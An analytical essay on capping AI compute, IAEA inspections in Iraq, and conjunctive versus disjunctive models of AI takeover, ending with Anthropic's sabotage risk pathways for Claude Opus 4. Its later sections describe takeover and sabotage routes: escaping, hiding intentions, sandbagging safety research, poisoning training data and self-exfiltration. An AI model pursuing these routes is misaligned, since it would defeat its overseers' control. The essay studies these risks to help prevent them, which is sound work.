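In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much other improvements had made up for a lack of better pretraining. He fitted a linear model that predicts capability from log-perplexity and release date, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The result was about the same for perplexity on code, web pages or other text, so Ord's worry about code may not matter much.

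If the estimate carried over to the leading companies, a perplexity cap would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over exactly, and it could be wrong in either direction. Companies under a cap would probably move staff and chips to reinforcement learning, which could speed up progress from that source. But some of the open-weight models may have improved by learning from stronger closed models, so a cap that slowed the closed models would slow the open-weight ones too.

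Reinforcement learning may also come to require a lot of compute as a substitute. In charts that OpenAI published for one of its first reasoning models, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised scores on a mathematics competition only about half as much as a tenfold increase in test-time compute. At that rate, an improvement that takes 100 times as much test-time compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

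Larsen and colleagues are less sure that a cap would hold back the developments that matter most. They find it plausible that reinforcement learning could fairly efficiently turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably help build smarter systems despite the cap. They also worry about an *overhang*, a stock of better pretraining methods that labs discover but can't yet use. If efficiency doubled every eight months during a two-year cap, a company that abandoned the cap could use an eightfold improvement all at once.

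They still favour the cap. A delay is useful even if labs later regain some of the progress, and they could add limits on other kinds of progress once they had a shared standard. This seems right as long as nobody treats the cap as proof that abilities have stopped growing.

### How well research labour can replace compute

A broader rule could limit all the compute that a company uses to improve its models. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for such a rule in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* The rule would still allow safety work and some other uses, but in unclear cases they would rather count too much than too little. Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning wouldn't get around the rule, because both improve the model. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is safe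 only if research ideas can't replace much compute.

Economists measure this kind of replaceability with the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose that a company's research progress Y depends equally on its compute K and its research labour L. In the standard formula, with elasticity σ and r = 1 − 1/σ, progress is

Y = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r).

If both inputs are 1, progress is 1. If research labour then rises to 100 while compute stays at 1, progress depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress is 1/(½ + ½ × 1/100), or about 1.98, and no amount of labour could raise it above 2. With an elasticity of 2, progress is (½ × 1 + ½ × 10)², or about 30, and more labour can raise it without limit. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula takes a slightly different form and progress is 10.

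A low elasticity means the exchange rate gets worse quickly as someone relies more on the substitute. A limit on compute would then hold progress back even if a company had enormous numbers of AI researchers. With a high elasticity, the limit would mostly change how companies do their research.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in a 2025 paper on whether a lack of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If labs buy much more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6. At that value, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply progress by about 35, even if compute stayed fixed.

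Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading AI models of the time. Those AI models grew quickly, so each experiment became more expensive even as each computing operation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was close to zero, which means that a hundredfold increase in labour would bring almost no extra progress.

Data from four companies over a decade isn't enough to settle which model is right, and people did nearly all of the research in that period. Anthropic's disclosure is relevant to the second model. If labs can keep advancing the frontier with training runs below 10²⁶ operations, as Kaplan expects, full-sized experiments need not keep using more compute, and the same stock of chips could keep running as many of them. Compute would then be less of a bottleneck than it was when leading models grew every year.

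Unlike human researchers, AI researchers need chips to run on. A limit on total compute that covered these chips as well as those used for experiments would restrict both research labor and experimental compute, so the elasticity of substitution between them would matter much less.

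## Iraq's uranium programme and the mapping of every route to a weapon

Nuclear inspections, like a cap on pretraining, can leave other routes open. In 1991 inspectors found that Iraq had spent much of the previous decade on a way of making weapons material that almost nobody was watching for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks civil nuclear programmes, now tries to list and monitor every plausible route to such material.

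### Two materials and several methods

Nuclear weapons use plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The IAEA Bulletin's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997) notes that separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium were the only materials the agency was then checking that could go directly into a weapon. Reactors produce plutonium while they run on uranium fuel, and a country then has to separate it from the used fuel. To use uranium instead, a country has to *enrich* it, which means raising the share of one rare variety, uranium-235.

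There are several ways to enrich uranium, including gas centrifuges, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. The United States used electromagnetic separation during the Second World War, then abandoned it for gaseous diffusion, which was cheaper and more efficient. By the 1980s most experts considered electromagnetic separation obsolete.

### What inspectors found after the war

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as *safeguards*. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year to check its reactors and fuel. In 1981 Israel bombed the largest reactor there, Osirak.

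In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), Davis and Kay, who both served on inspection teams in Iraq, report that Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the apparent head of the programme, told them the bombing led the government to switch from reactors to enrichment. If that is true, closing one route moved Iraq to another. But this account also suited Iraq, because it implied that Iraq had not cheated before the attack. Davis and Kay consider Iraq's original intentions unknown, while David Fischer, in his 1997 history of the IAEA, thinks it obvious with hindsight that Iraq had planned to make a bomb.

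From 1982, Iraq explored at least five enrichment methods. It decided against gaseous diffusion, partly because it expected that buying the necessary supplies would attract attention, but it still had other methods to choose from.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and sent the IAEA to inspect the nuclear one. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes how the first team arrived in May with orders to look for centrifuges. Iraq said that Tarmiya, a site north of Baghdad, was a transformer factory, but the team found that its electricity supply was far too large for one. A defector then described a huge electromagnetic enrichment programme, and veterans of the Manhattan Project studied the team's photographs of the buildings.

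In late June a second team arrived without warning at a military camp. Guards refused to let the inspectors in, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Others drove around the camp and photographed nearly a hundred lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had worked on electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

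Davis and Kay estimate that the programme cost $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Rolf Ekeus, who headed the UN commission on Iraq's weapons, thought that Iraq could have had enough material for a weapon within 12 to 18 months, while Davis and Kay estimated 18 to 30 months. Weapon designers from four countries who examined the captured documents in 1992 reportedly thought that Iraq was at least three years from a first crude weapon. Their estimate was longer partly because Iraq needed more than the material to build a weapon.

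### Why inspections missed it

IAEA inspectors were mainly auditors who compared the nuclear material at declared sites with the country's records to check that none was missing. Fischer concludes that these checks were good enough to show that Iraq had not diverted any significant amount from its declared programme. The checks couldn't detect the secret enrichment work, because it used none of that material. The inspectors' correct finding about the declared material was therefore no evidence about Iraq's other routes to a weapon.

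The inspectors visited not much more than a quarter of Tuwaitha, and a high bank of earth hid much of the rest. The agency could legally demand special inspections elsewhere, but it had never done so in Iraq, and no government had given it evidence of where to look. Its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

The agency's monitoring had a gap even for declared material. It set the number of visits by how much material each reactor held, and neither reactor in Iraq held enough for a weapon, although the two together did. In 1995 the agency learned that during the war Iraq had planned a "crash programme" to combine the fuel from both. Fischer finds the plan implausible for several reasons, but he argues that inspectors should have counted all the material in the country. That would have meant at least four visits a year, enough to detect such an attempt within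 three months instead of six. An evaluator who tests an AI system's abilities one at a time could make the same mistake, since two abilities that each look harmless may together be enough for a dangerous outcome.

### Why export controls missed it

Export controls also depended on lists, such as the "trigger list" kept by the Zangger Committee, a group of countries that supply nuclear goods. Members export equipment on the list only if the IAEA can apply safeguards. According to the committee's history of the list (Zangger Committee, 2026), members added detail on centrifuges in 1984 and on gaseous diffusion in February 1990. They did not add a detailed list for electromagnetic separation until April 1994, almost three years after inspectors photographed the convoy.

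Davis and Kay say that everything Iraq needed for the electromagnetic method was uncontrolled and available to any research laboratory. A second group of exporters, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had published guidelines in 1978 but did not meet regularly again until 1991. It then wrote rules for *dual-use* goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The group explains that one country, unnamed but clearly Iraq, had bought such goods and used them to build items on the control list. The list had blocked Iraq from buying the finished equipment abroad, and Iraq had made it in its own factories instead.

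These gaps stemmed from a shared assumption about which methods were worth watching. Davis and Kay call the neglect of electromagnetic separation a "major prewar intelligence error" and blame independent experts as well as the IAEA and national intelligence agencies. Some experts still found it hard to believe that Iraq had pursued this method after inspectors had begun to uncover the programme.

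The method was obsolete only because it cost more than the alternatives. An electricity company would never choose it to make reactor fuel, but Iraq wanted enough material for a few weapons, had cheap electricity to spare, and was able and willing to spend billions of dollars. Thorne adds that computers and other technology had improved a great deal since the 1940s. Analysts who rule out a route because it is inefficient assume that the other side cares about efficiency.

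### The Additional Protocol

In July 1991 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told its governing board that the agency could uncover secret programmes if it had three things: information about where to look, including from national intelligence; a clear right to visit those places at short notice; and the support of the Security Council. Some governments resisted at first because they thought the agency should check what countries declared and not go on "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material.

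In 1995 the agency used its existing powers to let inspectors visit key points in declared facilities without notice and take environmental samples, which can contain traces of secret nuclear work nearby. In May 1997 the board approved the *Additional Protocol*, which countries can add to their existing agreements with the agency. A country that accepts it must report much more about its nuclear industry and plans, including related manufacturing. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site, to factories that the country has listed, and to other locations that the agency identifies.

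The new methods had already worked once, in North Korea. In 1992 sample analysis showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, and American satellite images showed two buildings that looked like hidden waste stores. Blix demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but by the end of 1995 the agency still couldn't verify North Korea's declaration.

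Better detection therefore helps only if someone can act on it. The protocol is also voluntary, so the countries that cause the most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

### How the agency maps the paths

More access doesn't tell inspectors what to look for. For countries that have agreed to safeguards on all their nuclear material, the agency works this out through *acquisition path analysis*. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the method, which goes roughly as follows:

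1. Analysts gather what the agency knows about a country's nuclear facilities, materials and technical skills.
2. They list the technically plausible paths by which the country could obtain weapons-usable material, and break each path into steps.
3. They assess how capable the country is of completing each path and how long it would take.
4. They set a "technical objective" for each step, which is simply to detect that step if it happens.
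5. They rank the objectives, then decide which inspections and other checks to use and how often.

The analysis stops at the point where the country has the material, before it builds the weapon. A check is of little use if it comes after the country has finished. Under its older rules, the agency aimed to detect a diversion within a month if the material was nearly ready for a weapon, and within a year if it still needed a lot of processing.

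An imaginary country has declared a uranium plant and a research reactor, and its engineers could probably build an enrichment plant in secret. The agency's older rules counted a 20% chance of detection as low, 50% as medium and 90% as high. This example assumes that those figures apply and that the chances of detecting different steps are independent.

| Path | Steps, with the chance of detecting each | Chance of detecting at least one step |
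|---|---|---|
| Plutonium from declared uranium | Diverting uranium (90%), misusing the reactor (50%), separating plutonium in secret (20%) | 96% |
| Enriching declared uranium | Diverting uranium (90%), enriching it in secret (20%) | 92% |
| Enriching undeclared uranium | Obtaining uranium in secret (20%), enriching it in secret (20%) | 36% |

The average chance of detection over the three paths is about 75%, but a country that knows how inspectors work can choose the third path, as Iraq did, so the relevant figure is 36%. If the agency spends more on watching the reactor and raises the chance of detecting its misuse to 90%, the chance of detection on the first path rises from 96% to over 99%, but on the third it stays at 36%. If the agency instead raises the chance of detecting secret enrichment from 20% to 50%, the figure for the second path rises to 95% and for the third to 60%.

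This is why the agency ranks objectives partly by how many paths each one covers. It also considers the country's abilities, how close a step comes to weapons-usable material, and how well inspectors could detect it. A set of objectives that covers at least one step on every path resembles a blocking set, but inspectors can only detect the steps, not remove them.

The agency had used an earlier form of this analysis in the 1980s to write its *Safeguards Criteria*, a list of checks for each type of facility. The list did not explain the purpose of the checks, and the IAEA admits that completing them became more important than achieving that purpose. The agency began writing plans for whole countries in 2001. By 2014 it had plans for 53 countries and intended to extend them to all countries with safeguards agreements.

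### Judgement and equal treatment

When the IAEA's director general described these plans to the board in 2013, several member states asked for clarification. The agency held six technical meetings with them the following year and published a long reply. Much of the reply is about whether the agency would judge a country's intentions, whether it would treat countries equally, and whether it was giving itself new powers.

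The agency replies that path analysis covers only what a country could technically do, not what it intends. It says it treats countries equally because it follows the same procedures for all those with the same type of agreement, and adjusts its plans using only six factors, which it calls objective. It also says that the plans create no new legal obligations and that most of its information would still come from the countries themselves and its own inspections.

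The reply about powers is fairly convincing, because a country that hasn't accepted the Additional Protocol doesn't have to grant the access the protocol provides for. The reply about objectivity is weaker, because only some of the six factors, such as a country's nuclear facilities, are matters of fact. Others, such as how well the country cooperates and the agency's experience there, require judgement, and two honest analysts could disagree about whether a delayed visit was obstruction or bad organisation.

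Equal treatment here means using the same method for every country, even if some get more visits than others. That seems reasonable, since a country with no nuclear industry needs less inspection than one with a dozen reactors. The agreements themselves create a larger inequality, which better procedures can't remove. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty accept safeguards only at selected facilities, so the agency doesn't analyse every path open to them.

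The agency has also tried to make its analysts more consistent. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues describe Pathfinder, software that helps analysts map the paths and apply the same goals for how well to cover each one. This should reduce arbitrary differences between countries, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal a path that every analyst had dismissed. In the 1980s, such a tool could have left electromagnetic separation out of every country's map. Deciding what is "plausible" in the second step still takes judgement, and Thorne's advice after Iraq was to "keep an open mind and not discount any possibility".

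### Why a nearly complete list is possible

Listing every route is unusually practical for nuclear weapons because physics allows only a few suitable materials. The Zangger Committee's list of special materials contains only plutonium-239, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in either of two isotopes. Few enrichment methods are known, too. After its expansion in 1994, the committee's list covered centrifuges, diffusion, and aerodynamic, chemical, laser, plasma and electromagnetic methods. Someone might invent another, but it would still have to start with uranium and produce enriched uranium.

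The agency can therefore watch for the materials as well as particular machines. If inspectors in Iraq had found unexplained enriched uranium, they would have known something was wrong without knowing how Iraq had made it. Watching for materials gives some protection against routes that analysts have overlooked, though only where inspectors can take samples.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the agency's strength depends on this kind of physical evidence, since inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material. It warns that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution without this evidence unless its designers found a substitute. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy without leaving any material to sample.

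## AI takeover: many sufficient routes or many necessary steps

The IAEA can come close to listing every route to a nuclear weapon because all of them depend on a few materials. Nobody has a comparable list for an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain so much power that people permanently lose control of their future. Some writers argue that a takeover could happen in many different ways, so preventing it would be hard. Others break it down into steps that must all happen, which tends to make it look less likely.

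The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes two kinds of model. In a *disjunctive* model, any one of several conditions is enough to cause the disaster, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. In a *conjunctive* model, all the conditions must hold, so the disaster is at most as likely as the least likely condition. Both are simplifications, since a disaster might require either conditions A and B together or condition C alone.

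### Abilities that might each be enough

Critics often object that takeover scenarios depend on a long series of events. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala replied that there are several pathways, each of which could be enough, so blocking one of them doesn't make AI safe. He developed this argument into a book chapter, "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk" (2018).

To take over, an AI needs only the abilities it actually uses. It doesn't have to be superintelligent, meaning far better than people at practically everything, although it is in the usual scenario. Sotala calls the necessary abilities *crucial capabilities* and concentrates on three: biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala warns that if we watch only for superintelligence, we might miss a "dumb"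 AI that is good enough at one of these. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences. Access can also make up for ability, since a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if authorised to launch a nuclear arsenal.

The AI would also need freedom to act, and Sotala again lists alternatives. It might escape, or its owners might release it because they want to make money or commit a crime, because they think releasing it is ethical, because they are desperate, or because they trust it. It might also stay confined but be in charge in practice, because its advice has always been right and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

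Sotala also considers an outcome less extreme than world domination, in which an AI gains a *major strategic advantage*, defined as enough power to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million deaths or more. An AI might cause such a catastrophe without any prospect of ruling the world, especially if it has rivals. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and 30% if it waits a year, but there is an 80% chance that another AI will act during that year and ruin its plans. Waiting then gives it only a 6% chance of success, so the AI does better to act now, even though it will probably fail and may do great damage.

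In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave a different reason to doubt limits on single abilities. He argued that an AI with enough skill at *intelligence amplification* (improving AI systems, including itself) has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach", because it can build itself the skills it lacks, such as persuasion. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists Bostrom's six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. If he is right, limiting any of the other five would only delay an AI from acquiring it, unless intelligence amplification is limited too.

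Limiting an AI's capacity for intelligence amplification may not be enough either, because other skills could substitute for it. In the group's discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant suggested that an AI with superhuman social skills could get human researchers to improve it, and that one that was good at hacking or business could raise the money to pay them.

These exchanges would be hard to make, though. The AI would first need an ability that greatly exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, which is Bostrom's very demanding threshold for a superpower. Other people can also refuse to trade. When one member of the group imagined an AI so good at trading shares that it acquired much of the world's wealth, another answered that the world would close the stock markets first. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the notes quote, doubts that a large gain in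 intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. He points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, without giving any animal that kind of power over the world.

### Things that have to go right

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about takeover. He also calls the risk disjunctive, but he lists things people must get right rather than things an AI could do: the state of the world must leave room for a safe way to use advanced AI, researchers must solve the technical problem of giving AI the right aims, and the organisations building it must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. If survival requires all of these, failing at any one is enough for ruin.

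The estimated chance of survival depends heavily on how the conditions are related. Suppose survival requires ten conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met. The chance of survival is about 11% if the conditions are independent and 80% if they always hold or fail together.

Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. Adding conditions therefore can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He takes little comfort in this, citing the American government's response to COVID. He also says that some conditions trade off against each other, since a good enough technical solution might make careful teams or international coordination unnecessary. Safety can have substitute routes too, and a model that treats every condition as essential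 will overstate the danger.

A commenter, titotal, pointed out that Soares's list skips a step. It seems to assume that an AI with the wrong aims would defeat humanity, which titotal thinks is quite unlikely. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that evolution never selected human brains for science, so machines should be able to do far better. He pointed to the board game Go, where a professional last beat the best AI only about a year after an AI first beat a professional. This is good evidence that AI can overtake people quickly when the rules are fixed and it can practise as much as it likes. It is much weaker evidence about a conflict with governments and armies, which an AI can't rehearse millions of times.

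### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known conjunctive estimate is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith gives six premises about the period up to 2070 and assigns each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
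|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
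| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not change the six figures in the report. He had never put much weight on the exact number, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Anyone who now regards the first two premises as settled and keeps his other figures gets about 10%.

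Carlsmith's model is closer to Sotala's than it looks. The fifth premise doesn't specify how AI systems disempower humanity, so hacking, engineered diseases, manipulation and a slow handover of control all count towards its 40%. The first premise is similarly broad. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that many different advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would each be enough for AI to outperform humans quickly. These are all routes to a single step in Carlsmith's model, so someone convinced by the argument should raise that step's probability but keep the same chain of steps.

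Part of the remaining difference is in the outcomes that Carlsmith and Sotala consider. Carlsmith's figures imply a 13.5% chance of unintended power-seeking that does a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Many of the catastrophes Sotala worries about would be at least that bad but stop short of permanent disempowerment.

Carlsmith also concedes that his premises aren't strictly necessary. Researchers might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Someone might release one by accident, or an AI that lacked one of the properties in the first premise might seek power anyway. He therefore calls his estimate a lower bound and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for these cases. He leaves out cases where people use AI to seize power for themselves.

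### Whether long chains hide other routes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, distrusts this way of estimating. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, written during the 2016 American primaries, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

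Yudkowsky thinks such estimates can go wrong in three ways. First, people should estimate the probability of each stage assuming that the earlier ones have happened, but they rarely adjust enough for this. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than he seemed at the start. Second, people overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so not every listed stage has to happen. Third, they avoid very high probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages. If an event has ten stages, each 95% likely, its true chance is about 60%, but a cautious forecaster who says 85% for each stage will get about 20%.

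Yudkowsky doesn't think overlooked alternatives did much harm in Silver's case, where the first and third problems seem more important. When an unlikely event happens, that doesn't prove the forecast was wrong. In the comments, a forecasting tournament participant recalled that the best forecasters divided questions into stages all the time.

Carlsmith knew of the objection and tried restating his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. His better reply is that people can overlook steps in a short argument as easily as they can overlook alternatives in a long one.

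Jeff Kaufman made a similar point about alternative routes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each of a long list of failures. Yudkowsky had singled out this estimate as an especially bad case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he knew of only one serious route, scanning the frozen brain and running it as a computer program. Reviving the body directly was possible in theory, but he put the chance below 0.1% because the chemicals used to preserve it are so toxic.

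The alternatives add less risk when each has more demanding steps of its own. Suppose that the main route has a 5% chance and that there are three others, each with four steps, and that each step has a 30% chance. Each alternative then has a chance of only 0.8%, and together they add less than 2.5 percentage points. If they had two such steps instead of four, each would have a 9% chance, making it more likely than the main route. Sotala's alternatives have steps too. To use an engineered disease, an AI would need someone or something to do the laboratory work, and a slow handover needs years in which people keep trusting AI systems with more.

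Listing routes can also lead to the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that if someone slightly overestimates every route, the errors add up. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%. If an analyst puts each at 5% instead, the total is about 40%. Few people publish such a calculation, and the overestimate is harder to notice when someone says only that the case for a danger is disjunctive.

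### Routes that share a component

Combining the probabilities of several routes as though they were independent can give a badly wrong total, even if each probability is right. Four independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 34% chance that at least one succeeds. But the four routes might all need the same component, which has a 20% chance of being present, and each might independently have a 50% chance of succeeding when it is. Each route would still have a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds would be only 19%.

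| Number of routes, each with a 10% chance | Total if independent | Total if all need one component (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 20% |

In the last column, the total cannot exceed 20%, no matter how many routes someone adds. Closing one of the four routes lowers the total only from 18.75% to 17.5%, but removing the shared component closes them all. So what takeover routes have in common is the most useful thing to know about them.

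Long-term planning and the ability to act unnoticed are the obvious candidates. Carlsmith builds planning into his first premise. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI makes a long-term plan and hides its intentions until it is strong enough to act openly. Sotala's summary gives four example scenarios, however, and they don't all need these abilities:

| Sotala's scenario | Does an AI need a long-term plan? | Must it act unnoticed? | Must it escape? |
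|---|---|---|---|
| An AI improves itself, escapes, gathers resources in secret and strikes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People hand more and more decisions to AI systems because it pays | Not at first | No | No |
| Many weak AIs rebel early, each fearing that another will act first | Hardly | Briefly | Yes |
| A company's AI adviser makes it too powerful to stop and sabotages its rivals | Yes | Yes | No |

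The answers are a matter of judgement, but no column has a "yes" in every row. The second scenario is the hardest to fit because nobody has to be deceived. People know that the arrangement is risky and continue because it is profitable. Evidence that an AI is bad at deception would be reassuring about the first and fourth scenarios but nearly irrelevant to the second.

Even when several routes require the same ability, the AI may not have to supply it. A person who wants power could make the long-term plan and use an AI for the parts that need superhuman skill. Secrecy may be unnecessary if the AI acts faster than anyone can respond, or if its owner protects it. In the example with four routes, suppose a human accomplice also has an independent 25% chance of providing the shared ability. The total rises from 19% to 37.5%. If a developer then removes the ability from the AI altogether, the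 total falls to about 23%. That reduction is worthwhile, but all four routes stay open because the accomplice may still provide the ability.

All four scenarios involve AI systems whose aims conflict with people's, and Carlsmith's third and fourth premises are largely about the same problem. Giving AI systems aims that people can trust would therefore block many routes at once. But if the goal is to prevent any seizure of power, not just one by AI, a human user's bad aims can substitute for the AI's.

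Every route also requires people to fail to stop it, just as Mackie's house fire required the absence of a sprinkler. Soares's worry about competence and Carlsmith's fifth premise are both about this failure. It is a good target for prevention because a society that notices and corrects problems quickly is safer from routes that nobody has listed. But measures against one route can make another easier. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted groups. That may keep the models from dangerous users, but it also concentrates power, which is a bad outcome with its own routes.

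### Anthropic's nine pathways

These arguments are mostly about future systems, but a pilot report that Anthropic (2025) published in October applied the same kind of reasoning to an existing model, Claude Opus 4. The report assessed *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own, with aims its developers didn't intend, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It did not cover harm that people deliberately cause with the model.

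The assessors listed nine pathways. For each, they estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its hardest action would be.

| Pathway | How often | How complex |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | High | Low |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low | High |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later AI models to exploit | Low | High |
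| Corrupting the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaking secrets to damage the developer | Low | Low |
| Copying itself to an outside computer and surviving there | Low | High |
| Running an unauthorised copy inside the company | Moderate | High |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied |
| Skewing the information that reaches government leaders | High | Moderate |

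None of these events is a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic chose them because it expects nearly all of the risk to pass through one of them, or through something similar that the same precautions would address. An assessor who can rule out an AI's escape doesn't have to list the countless ways the world may go wrong afterward. The IAEA's path analysis also stops at an intermediate event.

The team developed the list through discussion rather than a formal procedure. In a 2025 talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the work took about six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The team kept refining the list until they felt "reasonably confident" that ruling out all nine would rule out sabotage more broadly.

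Anthropic gives two arguments for relying on its list of nine pathways. The first is that the nine are "sufficiently representative", so a strong case against each gives fairly high assurance overall. METR accepted this reasoning in its external review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But near the end of the report, Anthropic says that nobody understands these risks deeply and that it doesn't claim the list is complete. Its second, narrower argument is that the evidence in the report would also count against any other severe pathway.

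This second argument depends on components that different pathways share. The report makes three general claims about Opus 4: it is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, it can't reliably hide what it has done on such tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. The first two count against any pathway that needs complex actions. The third counts against any pathway that needs frequent misbehaviour, since a model without lasting goals would not keep working towards the same end in thousands of separate conversations.

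None of the three claims rules out a pathway that needs only one or two simple actions, such as the leak. Anthropic says the leak is the pathway it is least able to rule out, but also the one furthest from direct catastrophe. An unlisted pathway might be equally simple and do much more harm, like the faulty CrowdStrike update. Opus 4 may have had no way to send out such an update, but in that case its lack of access provides the protection, not the three claims.

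The components have possible substitutes too. METR thought it plausible that a very expensive scaffold, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts, could make Opus 4 reliable on many software tasks that take an hour. It didn't consider this strong evidence of danger, because of the cost and because serious sabotage would take much more ability than those tasks. An AI attempting sabotage would also have to arrange the thousand attempts itself without anyone noticing, whereas people set up the voting in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. METR's larger disagreement was that a model might act on a simple bad motive without ever writing it down, so it wouldn't need much skill at deception to hide it.

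Bowman's team originally hoped to make three independent arguments, each enough by itself to rule out every route: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't try, and that people would stop it if it did. They gave up on this because none of the three was strong enough alone. Bowman said the argument from inability was already "getting pretty dubious" for simple kinds of sabotage. The published report's conclusion depends on its findings about ability, goals and safeguards together, and Anthropic warns that a substantial change in any one of them could increase the risk substantially. Anthropic describes the risk as very low but not negligible, and gives no probability because its staff couldn't agree on one.

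Both the list and the general claims have since changed. Anthropic's 2026 report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, has eight numbered pathways and still includes a section for others. The pilot's first general claim was that the model was unreliable on complex tasks. According to METR's review (2026), the first of four claims is now that any model Anthropic trains with its current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
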